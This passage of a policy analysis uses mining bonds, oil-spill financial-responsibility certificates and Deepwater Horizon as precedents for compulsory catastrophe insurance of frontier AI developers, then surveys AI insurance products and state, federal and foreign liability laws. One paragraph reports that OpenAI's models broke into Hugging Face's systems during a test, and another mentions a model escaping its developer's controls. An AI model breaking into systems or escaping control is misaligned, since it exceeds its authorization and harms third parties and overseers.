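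A regulator's power to raise individual bonds is useful, but a company whose wells are mostly idle has little income to pay for a bigger bond, and a surety has little reason to sell it one. Utah's coal regulator ran into the same problem. Under a higher minimum, companies pay for larger bonds while their wells still earn income.

The public comment period on the proposal closed on August 24, 2026, and the cut needs a final rule to take effect. The Bureau of Land Management has separately given existing operators until June 22, 2027 to meet the $500,000 statewide minimum, a year longer than the 2024 rule allowed (*BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*). Many companies may therefore never have to post the higher amount. KFGO's *Interior’s oil rule changes silence landowners, put land at risk, groups say* (2026) describes the objections of a North Dakota rancher who owns land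 above federal minerals and would have to live with any wells left unplugged.

State bonds are often too small as well. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with the actual cost of plugging orphan wells in 13 states and found that the bonds were below the average cost in 11.

Small bonds are politically easier because a company pays for its bond now, while the public may not have to pay for the clean-up for decades. In August 2016, after the coal bankruptcies, federal officials advised states to accept no new self-bonds, but the government later withdrew that advice after a presidential order to review rules that might burden energy production. Companies also look for weaker rules, and Boyd cites an audit that found mine owners moving land from federal to private ownership because the state required smaller bonds. Some states let old wells keep their original bonds, and some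 rules exempted the smallest mines. Large oil companies often sell aging wells to financially weaker operators, which may leave the regulator with little more than the bond to pay for the clean-up.

### When a strict bond costs more than it saves

Governments may sometimes be right to accept a weak bond. Insley (2024), in *Environmental bonds and public liability for resource extraction site cleanup*, modeled a gas well in Alberta whose owner has no other assets. The owner decides whether to drill, when to produce and when to close the well as gas prices change. The owner can escape the C$135,000 clean-up by going bankrupt, leaving the government to pay. Insley compared a refundable deposit for the full clean-up cost with no bond.

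| Expected value, in thousands of Canadian dollars | Full deposit | No bond |
|---|---|---|
| To the company | 215 | 226 |
| To the government, after clean-up costs | 1,038 | 1,051 |
| Total | 1,253 | 1,277 |

The government does slightly better without the bond, even though it may have to clean up the site. Taxes and royalties already deter companies from drilling some worthwhile wells, and the bond deters a few more, so the government loses more revenue than it saves on clean-up. When Insley removed income taxes and royalties, the two policies were almost exactly equal.

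A tenfold increase in the clean-up cost makes the bond look worse, because the deposit prevents more drilling. A surety would have to charge about 11% of the clean-up cost each year to break even, while companies typically pay 3% to 5%. But the result reverses if the clean-up cost starts rising by 18% a year late in the lease. The deposit then gives the company a reason to close the well before the cost climbs, while a company with no bond leaves the growing bill to the government.

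The difference in the main case is only 2%, but the model omits some of the purposes of bonds. In the model, the company cannot reduce the clean-up cost by operating more carefully, and the government cleans up every abandoned site, whereas real orphan wells can leak for years before anyone plugs them. Insley also assumes that the deposit earns interest at a rate equal to the company's cost of capital. A lower rate would discourage drilling more. She expects strict bonds to do better in mining, where clean-up costs are larger and depend more on how the company operates.

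### Which lessons apply to AI

Mackie and Fogleman distinguish the certain cost of closing a site from the cost of an accident that may never happen. A mining bond mostly covers closure, while an AI catastrophe is an accident that may never happen. Early's *Bond What You Know and Insure What You Don't* considers surety bonds suitable for relatively certain costs. A surety can study a reclamation plan and expect the mine operator to carry it out. A frontier AI developer has no comparable task that would end the risk of a catastrophe.

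The usual remedies for low estimates would therefore help much less with AI. Mining regulators can check a company's figures against the cost of restoring hundreds of forfeited sites, but there is no record of what an AI catastrophe costs. Automatic increases in bond amounts would still be useful. Federal well bonds lost most of their value because raising them took a political decision, and AI capabilities change much faster than the cost of plugging a well.

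Because the law forbids mines that are expected to cause lasting water pollution, it does not require operators to set aside money for that risk at the start. An AI law could make the same mistake by banning models that might cause a catastrophe and then requiring approved developers to cover only smaller harms. If an approval turned out to be wrong, there would be no cover for the catastrophe when it was most needed.

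The case against self-insurance is stronger for AI than for coal. The coal companies failed mainly because demand for coal fell, and most of their business survived to pay for new bonds. An AI catastrophe could ruin even a very rich developer at once, so having passed a net-worth test the previous year would do little to ensure that victims were paid.

Regulators might find it easier to enforce a bond against an AI developer than against a coal company. Closing a coal mine stops its income and leaves a hole to be filled, whereas shutting down a dangerous model removes much of the danger, unless someone has published or stolen its weights. But a government that depended on the developer's models might be as reluctant to act as Wyoming was.

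Insley's argument for weak bonds is less persuasive for AI, because it works best when the clean-up cost is small, known and largely beyond the company's control, and an AI developer's choices could greatly affect the harm. Her broader point still applies, since a requirement that stops useful AI development loses the benefits of that development, even if the loss never appears in the public accounts.

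A mining-style bond could still pay for specific tasks if an AI developer went bankrupt. Someone would have to guard or delete the model's weights, preserve records that investigators might need, and shut down the company's services safely. A regulator could estimate those costs, collect the money in advance and return it when the work was done. The bond would be tiny compared with the cost of a catastrophe, but it would keep a bankrupt company's most dangerous assets from being left unguarded.

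## Proof of ability to pay for oil spills

A mining bond pays for work that a company expects to do, whereas proof of ability to pay for oil spills covers an accident that most ships never have. In 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded by requiring ship operators to prove in advance that they could pay for such an accident. The insurers that covered most of the world's ocean-going ships refused to provide the proof, so the law is a good test of the claim that compulsory insurance must fail if insurers won't sell it.

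### How the certificates work

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, most ships above 300 gross tons (a measure of a ship's volume) need a certificate of financial responsibility to use American waters. The US Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility—Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds* (2021) extended the requirement to all tank vessels above 100 gross tons. According to the UK P&I Club's *Circular 2/95* (1995), when the Act's certificates became compulsory for tankers in December 1994, a ship without one risked detention and fines of up to $25,000 a day under each of two laws. An operator can get a certificate by passing a test of its finances or by finding a guarantor, such as an insurer or surety.

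Liability is strict but capped by tonnage. The 1990 cap for a large tanker was $1,200 per gross ton. A 2023 adjustment raised it to $2,500 for double-hulled tankers and $4,000 for single-hulled ones. The cap does not apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. States can also impose their own unlimited liability.

The guarantee is stronger than ordinary marine insurance. Shipowners' insurers normally reimburse owners for what they have paid, so they may owe nothing if an owner goes bankrupt before paying. Under the Act, victims can sue the guarantor directly. The guarantor can raise the owner's own defenses or show that the owner caused the spill willfully, but it must pay even if the owner lied or stopped paying premiums. At a June 1996 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Federal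 Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility* (1997), an insurer said it might charge $200 to cover what the owner called a deck barge, then owe $10 million when the vessel turned out to be an oil barge that had broken in half.

In return, the guarantor never owes more than the amount of the guarantee, even if the owner's liability is unlimited. Weil's proposal for AI has the same structure, with unlimited liability for the developer and a fixed amount of compulsory cover.

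The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for harm above the cap, up to a limit for each spill. It also pays when nobody knows who spilled the oil, which was true of half its cases by 1996. Most of its money has come from a tax on oil. The fund grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The IRS confirmed that the tax of 9 cents a barrel expired at the end of 2025, and The Tax Adviser still described it as expired in June 2026.

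### A $900 million spill

Suppose a double-hulled tanker of 80,000 gross tons causes a spill that costs $900 million. At $2,500 a ton, the cap on the owner's liability is $200 million. (The certificate also requires $300 a ton, or $24 million, for spills of other hazardous substances.) The owner's insurer covers oil pollution up to $1 billion, and a separate company has guaranteed the $200 million.

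| Situation | Owner's insurer | Guarantor | Trust fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap applies, insurer pays | $200 million | – | $700 million |
| Cap applies, insurer refuses and owner has no money | – | $200 million | $700 million |
| Gross negligence, insurer pays | $900 million | – | – |
| Gross negligence, insurer refuses and owner has no money | – | $200 million | $700 million |

Victims should recover $900 million in every case, but payment may be slow. A congresswoman at the 1996 hearing described a company in her district that had spent more than two years and tens of thousands of dollars pursuing a claim against the fund.

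The fund did little to encourage care. The oil tax was the same however safe the ship was, so an owner protected by the cap had no financial reason to prevent the last $700 million of harm.

### The insurers refuse

Most large shipowners buy liability insurance from mutual insurers they own, called protection and indemnity clubs. In the early 1990s these clubs covered oil spills up to $500 million, and owners could buy another $200 million. But the clubs would not act as guarantors under the new Act. They feared American courts would hold them liable without limit, and according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, they called the risks uninsurable.

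The Coast Guard found no support for that fear in the law. Its interim rule, *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994), pointed out that the clubs already accepted direct lawsuits, with no defenses based on the policy, under a 1969 international treaty. That treaty set lower limits on shipowners' liability and made them almost impossible to break. The Coast Guard concluded that the industry's real objection was to the new liability for shipowners, who controlled the clubs. A mutual owned by AI developers might similarly refuse cover if its members wanted to defeat the law requiring it.

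Because the clubs had a near-monopoly on cheap pollution cover, opponents predicted that oil would stop reaching the United States. One letter, quoted in The Royal Gazette, warned of "a serious disruption of our nation's imported oil supply". The Coast Guard called this the "train-wreck" scenario and thought it unlikely, since other guarantors would probably appear and shipowners could vote to change their clubs' policy. But the dispute helped delay the rule. The Coast Guard proposed it in September 1991 and received more than 300 letters. It set December 28, 1994, as the first deadline for tankers, more than four years after Congress passed the Act.

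### Who took their place

Three new schemes competed to provide the guarantees. One, OPAClub, asked each owner for a bank letter of credit worth ten times the owner's premium, according to Marine Link's *OPA 90 Update*. *Letters of credit sunk OPAClub* (Garfield, 1994) reported that the scheme collapsed two weeks before the deadline because owners could not or would not tie up that much money.

The other two, First Line and Shoreline, began operating from Bermuda on time. First Line could guarantee up to $300 million and Shoreline up to $395 million, both backed by large reinsurers. Some ship operators instead used surety bonds or relied on their own finances. In its final rule (1996), the Coast Guard reported that far more ships were self-insured than before the deadline, although it considered self-insurance "far from an ideal" method.

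Trade did not stop. The head of the International Chamber of Shipping, who still opposed the rule, told the 1996 hearing that there had been "no train wreck" and that he knew of no disruption to the flow of oil and no obvious increase in consumer prices. A handful of companies refused to carry heavy oils to the United States, but they objected to the liability itself rather than the rule. Royal Dutch/Shell had stopped sending its tankers to American ports other than a deepwater terminal off Louisiana, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Spills, Safety Again Chief Industry Environmental Worries*.

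The certificates cost much less than officials had feared. The Coast Guard's worst-case estimate was about $450 million a year, but by 1996 it put the actual cost at about $70 million. First Line's listed minimum was $25,000 for each of a tanker's first 20 visits in a year, or $500,000 for all 20. Shoreline charged up to $12,000 a visit for some ships.

Prices then fell as more sellers arrived. One of them, SIGCo, opened in November 1996 with help from the managers of three of the clubs that had refused to give guarantees, according to the UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/98* (1998). By 1998 a dry cargo ship could get a surety bond for $1,000. Mulrenan's *Shoreline still free of claims* (1998) reported that Shoreline's total premiums fell from $30.6 million to $12.7 million in a year, even though it gained 475 members. Divided by the tonnage it covered at the end of each year, its premiums fell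 from roughly 55 cents a ton to 19 cents.

The cost was harder on smaller companies. OMI Petrolink, a $50 million company that moved oil from very large tankers to smaller ships, told the hearing that it had spent more than $1 million on certificates in 1995. It could not pass the cost on to customers because a larger competitor insured itself. Petrolink argued that the money would have done more good spent on training crews and inspecting ships.

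### Why a replacement was possible

The clubs kept insuring shipowners against spills, so the new guarantors did not have to replace them completely. First Line and Shoreline required their customers to keep the clubs' cover. A guarantor would have to pay only if a club refused or failed to. It could then sometimes recover the money from the shipowner, and First Line's terms always required repayment. Shoreline first offered to be the main insurer for spills. When it let the clubs keep that role, it cut its quoted rate for an old tanker carrying heavy oil from 87 to 46 cents per ton of carrying capacity per voyage.

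Shipowners called the result "phantom insurance" because they were paying a second company to guarantee cover they already had. A spill manager with more than 25 years' experience testified that the clubs had never failed to pay. By October 1998 Shoreline, whose guarantees covered more than 70 million gross tons of shipping, had received no claims. The guarantees protected victims against a bankrupt owner or a disputed policy, but those problems were evidently rare.

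An insurer's refusal to sell cover is therefore weak evidence that nobody else will. Competitors could also sell the AI cover that some insurers are now excluding. But a company that guaranteed a frontier developer against catastrophe would probably have no other insurer to pay claims first. It would have to price the whole risk without a long record of claims like the clubs'. The oil precedent would be most useful if ordinary AI insurance already existed and the law only had to make it more dependable.

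### Deepwater Horizon

The Act treats offshore oil wells differently from ships. A well's operator must pay all clean-up costs, but in 2010 the Act capped the operator's liability for other damage at $75 million, with exceptions like those for ships. An operator in federal waters must usually prove that it can pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on how much oil it could spill.

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for nearly three months. By early 2018 BP put its costs, including fines, at about $65 billion. That was more than 400 times the largest sum the law could have required it to guarantee.

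BP could pay because it had earned more than $16 billion in 2009, owned assets it could sell, and suspended its dividend. In a court filing in October 2010, BP (2010) waived the cap on its liability while denying that it had been grossly negligent. By then it had agreed with the White House to set aside $20 billion for claims. The cap was probably worth little to BP anyway, because a finding of gross negligence would remove it, and a judge made that finding in 2014. BP also wanted to keep drilling in American waters. According to its filing, the other companies that might be liable, including its partners in the well, had not expressly waived their own caps.

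Suppose a hypothetical small operator with $500 million in assets and $150 million of insurance had caused $20 billion of clean-up costs and other damage. The operator and its insurer would have paid at most $650 million. The trust fund could then spend no more than $1 billion on one spill, which would have brought the total to $1.65 billion, or about 8% of the cost. Richer partners might have paid some of the rest. But the operator would probably have gone bankrupt while oil was still leaking, and the government relied heavily on BP's engineers and equipment to stop the flow.

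The Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* listed possible reforms, including a higher cap on damages, proof of ability to pay larger amounts, and more money for the trust fund. Federal officials later raised the cap to $133.65 million, effective January 2015. According to BOEM (2014), the agency that oversees offshore energy leases, this was the largest increase the Act allowed, because officials could adjust the cap only for inflation. A 2023 adjustment raised it to about $168 million. After another spill like BP's, an operator that kept the protection of the cap would still owe only a tiny part of the damage under federal law.

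Deepwater Horizon is therefore weak evidence for the financial assurance rule. Victims were lucky that the company responsible for the well could pay. The richest AI companies might also be able to pay for a $65 billion disaster, but a developer worth $50 billion could not, and a rule requiring each of them to prove it could pay $150 million would hardly change that.

### Did the certificates prevent spills?

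At the 1996 hearing, the Coast Guard official in charge of the certificates said companies were maintaining and running their ships better. He credited the certificates with part of the improvement, but the rule had applied to tankers for only 18 months, and the Act had introduced several other changes. It required new tankers to have double hulls, set dates for retiring single-hulled ones, and made operators plan their response to spills.

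Tanker spills were also falling before the Act. ITOPF, a shipowner-funded organization that advises on spills, counted an average of about 25 large tanker spills a year worldwide in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s and 3 in the 2000s. The largest fall came before the United States required the new certificates, although earlier American and international rules had required some proof of ability to pay.

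The evidence for double hulls is better. In a 2011 study of accidents in American waters, Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated that double hulls reduced the amount of oil spilled by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. No comparable estimate seems to exist for the certificates.

The guarantors gave owners some reason to improve their ships. First Line charged older tankers more and gave a 15% discount for a double hull, which would save an owner about $75,000 a year at its minimum rate. But a second hull costs millions of dollars, and the law made double hulls compulsory anyway. The guarantors had less reason than the clubs to study a ship closely, since the clubs would normally pay first. The certificates may have made owners more careful by ensuring that those with little money could not escape liability, but this argument is theoretical.

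### Iranian oil in 2012

If the law requires insurance for an activity, whoever controls the insurance can stop the activity. International treaties require tankers to carry proof of pollution cover to enter most oil-importing countries. In 2012 the shipowners' clubs insured about 95% of the world's tankers, and most of the clubs either operated from Europe or depended on European reinsurance. From July 1 that year, the European Union banned its companies from insuring ships carrying Iranian oil, including oil bound for Asia.

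South Korea suspended its imports of Iranian oil until Iran offered to deliver the oil in its own tankers, with its own insurance. Japan's parliament passed a law letting the government guarantee up to $7.6 billion for each tanker. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012, although Europe's ban on buying the oil and American banking sanctions also contributed.

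In 1994 new companies could replace the clubs because reinsurers in London and Bermuda were free to back them. In 2012 the law barred European reinsurers too, so replacement cover came mainly from governments. If AI insurance were compulsory, the countries where the main reinsurers operate could similarly stop a foreign developer from getting the cover its own country's law required, unless its government provided a guarantee instead.

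## What cover AI developers can get and what the law requires

When the shipowners' clubs refused to guarantee payment for American oil spills, other companies took their place, because the law required shipowners to have a guarantor. No statute in force in late 2026 appears to require a frontier developer to insure against a catastrophe or post a bond. Developers can buy some cover voluntarily, but far less than the harm they might cause.

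### Insurers prepare to exclude AI

Most businesses that use AI rely on general insurance policies written before generative AI became common. These policies don't mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for an AI's mistakes without having charged for the risk. Insurers call this silent cover, and many want to end it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to exclude AI losses. By April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests.

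Some exclusions are worded very broadly. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. But insurers don't have to apply an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, another large insurer, has secured one and has no current plans to use it. Abraham and Sharkey, who expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, note that existing policies already pay some AI claims. The next exclusions may be stricter, because the company that drafts standard American policy wording confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

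These exclusions mainly hurt the businesses that use AI, and developers' contracts leave those businesses with most of the loss. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that pays $1 million a year and loses $30 million through a model's error could recover at most $1 million from OpenAI, and might have no insurance for the rest. Copyright claims are an exception, because the large developers promise to pay those for their customers. These contracts do not bind third parties, so someone hurt by a customer's AI system can still sue the developer if the law gives them a claim.

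### The policies on sale

A few companies sell insurance written for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover per customer against faulty output and breaches of regulations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million and requires customers to pass its audit standard, with outside tests every quarter. Munich Re has sold a narrower product since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for a model's accuracy or error rate, and the insurer pays if the model misses it.

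Insurers find these policies easier to write when the customer controls the model. In 2024, AXA XL added cover to its cyber policy for companies that build or run their own generative models, but not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Frontier developers control their models completely, which may make them easier to insure. But $50 million would cover only 0.01% of the $500 billion disaster in the worked example, and a policy that pays when accuracy slips was not designed for an attack on a power grid.

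### What OpenAI and Anthropic have bought

The largest policy reported for a frontier developer is OpenAI's. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. OpenAI may have bought more since. Even $300 million is only 15% of the $2 billion that Trout would require, and 1.5% of the $20 billion he thinks commercial insurers could offer one company.

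Anthropic has already faced a larger claim. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued over its use of their books. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay the full amount. CSIS says the company paid the settlement from its balance sheet, while EconoFact considers it unclear how much of the money was Anthropic's own. The settlement shows that ordinary litigation can exceed a leading developer's cover, though it is a poor guide to what insurers would do after a catastrophe.

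In its prospectus, published in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warns investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). For a catastrophe, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic adds that insurers may also lack the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger in a prospectus, so the warning alone proves little, but it matches what brokers and insurers have told reporters and researchers.

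OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, and Anthropic has also reportedly considered using investors' money to pay future settlements. Neither approach brings in an outsider to judge the risk or adds to the money available, so victims would benefit only if the law kept the company's other creditors from claiming the money set aside.

### Much richer than they were

Anthropic could pay a large claim without any insurer. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its valuation has also risen. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, examined a valuation of $965 billion in June, and the Associated Press put the figure at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of public trading in November. Trout asked in 2025 which developers could survive a $20 billion liability. Anthropic now clearly could, and its November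 valuation is nearly 30 times the one he used.

The change also affects the worked example. Under strict liability, the $1 billion precaution pays for itself once the developer has $200 billion at stake. If Anthropic could lose only its $131 billion in cash, the precaution would save it about $0.66 billion a year, which is less than the precaution costs. But a judgment that bankrupted the company would also cost its shareholders their shares. At anything like the present share price, they would gain from the precaution even without compulsory insurance.

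Victims are in a weaker position than that suggests. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. After a disaster, suppliers might claim for broken contracts alongside the injured while the company's revenue and share price collapsed. The main reason to require Anthropic to carry cover is therefore now to get victims paid, more than to make the company careful, though both reasons still matter for a developer worth $50 billion.

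### American laws rely on fines

California has come closest to making financial liability the main tool. Its SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. The attorney general could have sought damages and, for a first violation that caused serious harm, a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The bill also directed courts to disregard company structures set up to escape liability. That would have discouraged developers from moving dangerous work into a thinly funded subsidiary, but the bill did not require anyone to show that they could pay.

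State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, described it as the more "liability-focused" of his two bills in an interview quoted by LawAI. His second bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state and foreign measures up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law.

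The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that threatened imminent catastrophe. The House referred it to two committees in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A developer that violated an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million a day per violation (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). At that maximum, one year-long violation would cost Anthropic $3.65 billion, less than 3% of its cash. A willful violation would also be a crime.

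Fines give developers little reason to buy insurance, because insurers often cannot lawfully pay them. Developers are also fined only if they break a rule, so one that follows every rule and still causes a disaster pays no fine. The emergency power also leaves the burden of proof with the government, since the secretary would have to justify any order a developer challenged.

The FRONTIER Act might also prevent states from requiring financial assurance. It would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A state law that made developers insure against catastrophe would probably count as such an obligation, so supporters of Weil's plan would have to persuade Congress instead.

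### Europe dropped the idea, and China wants more AI

In a resolution of October 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for anyone operating a high-risk AI system, backed by mandatory insurance. But it capped total compensation for deaths and injuries from one operation of a system at €2 million. If a single failure killed 100 people, their families would have received an average of €20,000 each. The Parliament chose a low limit partly with insurers in mind, since a low limit makes insurance easy to buy, but the scheme would have done almost nothing about catastrophes as a result.

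The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of the AI liability law it proposed in 2022, then withdrew the proposal in 2025. A separate 2024 law extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, but does not require sellers to insure against that liability.

China is also promoting AI insurance, but CSIS sees this as a way to get companies to adopt AI faster and describes no duty on developers to buy catastrophe cover. In March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. The guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialized policies, and for trials in three regions, including those around Beijing and Shanghai. The state-controlled insurer PICC already covers claims that AI-generated content has infringed someone's copyright, used their likeness or damaged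 their reputation. If the reserves make insurance cheap for careful and careless companies alike, they will resemble the flat-rate tank fund in Illinois, which gave owners no reason to prevent leaks.

### Strict liability without proof of funds

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for American states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for disasters, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The disasters covered include those that cause at least 100 deaths, serious injury to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill sets no limit on damages, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers.

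The bill has no clause on insurance, bonds or proof of ability to pay. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes harm so large that no "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb" it. Harm on that scale is a reason not to require full cover, but it hardly justifies leaving cover out of the bill altogether. As the bill stands, a $50 billion developer would still be judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay the damages it owed for such harm.

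As a partial substitute, the bill would let victims recover all their damages from any one of the frontier developers that contributed to a model. Suppose developer X, with $400 billion in assets, publishes a model's weights, and developer Y, with $50 billion, trains the model further. The result causes $300 billion of harm, and a court finds Y 80% responsible. Victims can collect the full $300 billion from X. X can then claim Y's share of $240 billion, but Y has only $50 billion, so X pays $250 billion. X therefore has a strong reason to care who builds on its model, much as Friedman's plan would give rivals a reason to watch one another. Unlike Friedman's plan, the bill would make only developers who helped to make the model pay. If Y had trained its model alone, victims could have collected only $50 billion.

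A developer that publishes weights would be liable for foreseeable disasters in the five years after release. This time limit would make such releases easier to insure, because the risk from published weights otherwise has no natural end date. Insurers could still face claims long after the five years, because victims could sue up to six years after they discovered an injury, or should have discovered it, and some injuries take years to appear.

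### The case for liability shields

Other proposals would limit developers' liability in exchange for safety measures. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes Illinois Senate Bill 3444, under which a developer would not have owed damages for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois instead enacted a law that requires audits and makes developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

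A liability shield has advantages that its critics tend to understate. Courts decide what counted as reasonable care only after an accident, and their decisions are hard to predict, so a developer might reasonably prefer a standard it can read in advance. The threat of lawsuits also encourages secrecy. Cyber insurers found that lawyers were advising investigators not to write reports. A developer that gains protection by publishing what it knows has less reason to hide it. And if a company could never pay for a $500 billion disaster, victims lose less than it seems by giving up the right to sue.

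That last argument has weakened as developers have grown richer. Victims of a disaster caused by Anthropic would lose a claim on more than $100 billion in cash. Another problem with the Illinois shield was that a developer could owe all of a $900 million property loss but none of a $1.1 billion one, so it would have more financial reason to prevent the smaller accident. Nuclear operators are also protected from the largest claims, but Congress requires them to arrange about $16 billion of private money first.

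The table applies three liability rules to the worked example's $50 billion developer and its $1 billion precaution. In the middle row, victims are assumed to have a 50% chance of proving their case, whether or not the developer took the precaution.

| Liability rule | Developer's expected payment per year | What the precaution saves it | Fair price of insuring the other $450 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
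| Strict liability | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Victims win half the time | $0.25 billion | $0.125 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Full shield | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under a full shield, requiring developers to insure would achieve nothing, as Weil and Arnold warned.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a narrower exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. They would still be liable for some of their own failures, such as letting a model escape their controls, but insurers would have no reason to charge them for the risk that a customer uses a model to build a weapon. California's SB 813, which failed,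 would also have protected developers certified by licensed private bodies. Weil's objection to auditors whom developers choose and pay applies to both proposals.

The legal protection varies widely in strength. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August 2026, would presume that a verified developer is not liable for the risks its verifier had checked. Victims could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, lying to the verifier or hiding a serious risk discovered later. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough, so a verified developer would have little liability left to insure.

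Connecticut enacted a milder version in June 2026. From July 2027 the state may license up to five verifiers in a voluntary trial, and courts will give their findings a defined weight as evidence. A developer or user of AI that passes verification can still lose a lawsuit, so it has a reason to insure. Its insurer can use the verifier's report to set the premium. That makes Connecticut's approach the easiest of these to combine with compulsory cover. CSIS recommends licensed verifiers partly for this reason, though its paper received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea.

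### Relying on the law as it is

The Trump administration favors neither a liability shield nor a new duty to insure. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would make AI safer than new rules would. A new White House task force has also told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but it did not say what would happen if they didn't.

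This approach preserves some incentive to insure, and it avoids fixing standards in law before anyone knows which precautions work. But Eastland reports that few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how courts should divide responsibility between the developer and the user who gave the instructions. That uncertainty discourages insurance, because a developer that expects to win in court sees little need for a policy, and an insurer that cannot tell who would win will charge more or decline to offer cover. Existing law also does nothing about developers that cannot afford to pay damages.

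The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of what a victim can expect. OpenAI's models broke into the company's systems during a test, and OpenAI acknowledged this five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to rely on. It asked for a complete log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the AI community's defenses. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when CSIS published its paper.

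## Whether the risk of an AI catastrophe can be priced

Insurers who exclude AI from their policies often say that they cannot price it. That claim combines three separate questions: whether anyone can estimate the probability of a disaster, whether an insurer will set a price without a good estimate, and whether the price falls when a developer becomes safer. Insurers sold nuclear cover in 1957 with hardly any accidents to study, so they can evidently set a price without knowing the odds. But insurance gives a developer a reason to take care only if its own premium falls when it acts more safely.

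### How a premium is built

Apart from running costs, a premium for catastrophe cover has three parts. The expected loss is the payout multiplied by its probability. A charge for uncertainty allows for the chance that the insurer's estimate is too low. The cost of capital is what the insurer pays investors to keep enough money available for the claim.

Suppose a group of insurers covers a $100 billion loss, and three experts put its yearly probability at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The expected loss ranges from $10 million to $1 billion a year, depending on which expert is right. Averaging the three probabilities gives 0.37%, or $370 million a year, and the highest estimate accounts for nine-tenths of that.

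Insurers have reasons to price even higher than the average. An insurer that charges too little could go bankrupt, which is worse than losing a client by charging too much. The developer also knows more about its system than the insurer does, and will be most eager to buy when the price is too low. If several insurers bid, the winner is likely to be the one that underestimated the risk most, so a sensible bidder raises its estimate. An insurer that prices as if the probability were 1% adds $630 million a year for uncertainty.

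The cost of capital can be much larger than either of these amounts. If investors want 12% a year and the money set aside earns 4%, as in the earlier bond example, each dollar set aside costs 8 cents a year. An insurer that set aside the full $100 billion would pay $8 billion a year. An insurer with many unrelated policies can use the same capital to back several of them, so it might need only $10 billion for this one.

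| Probability the insurers use | Expected loss | Premium if they hold $100 billion | Premium if they hold $10 billion |
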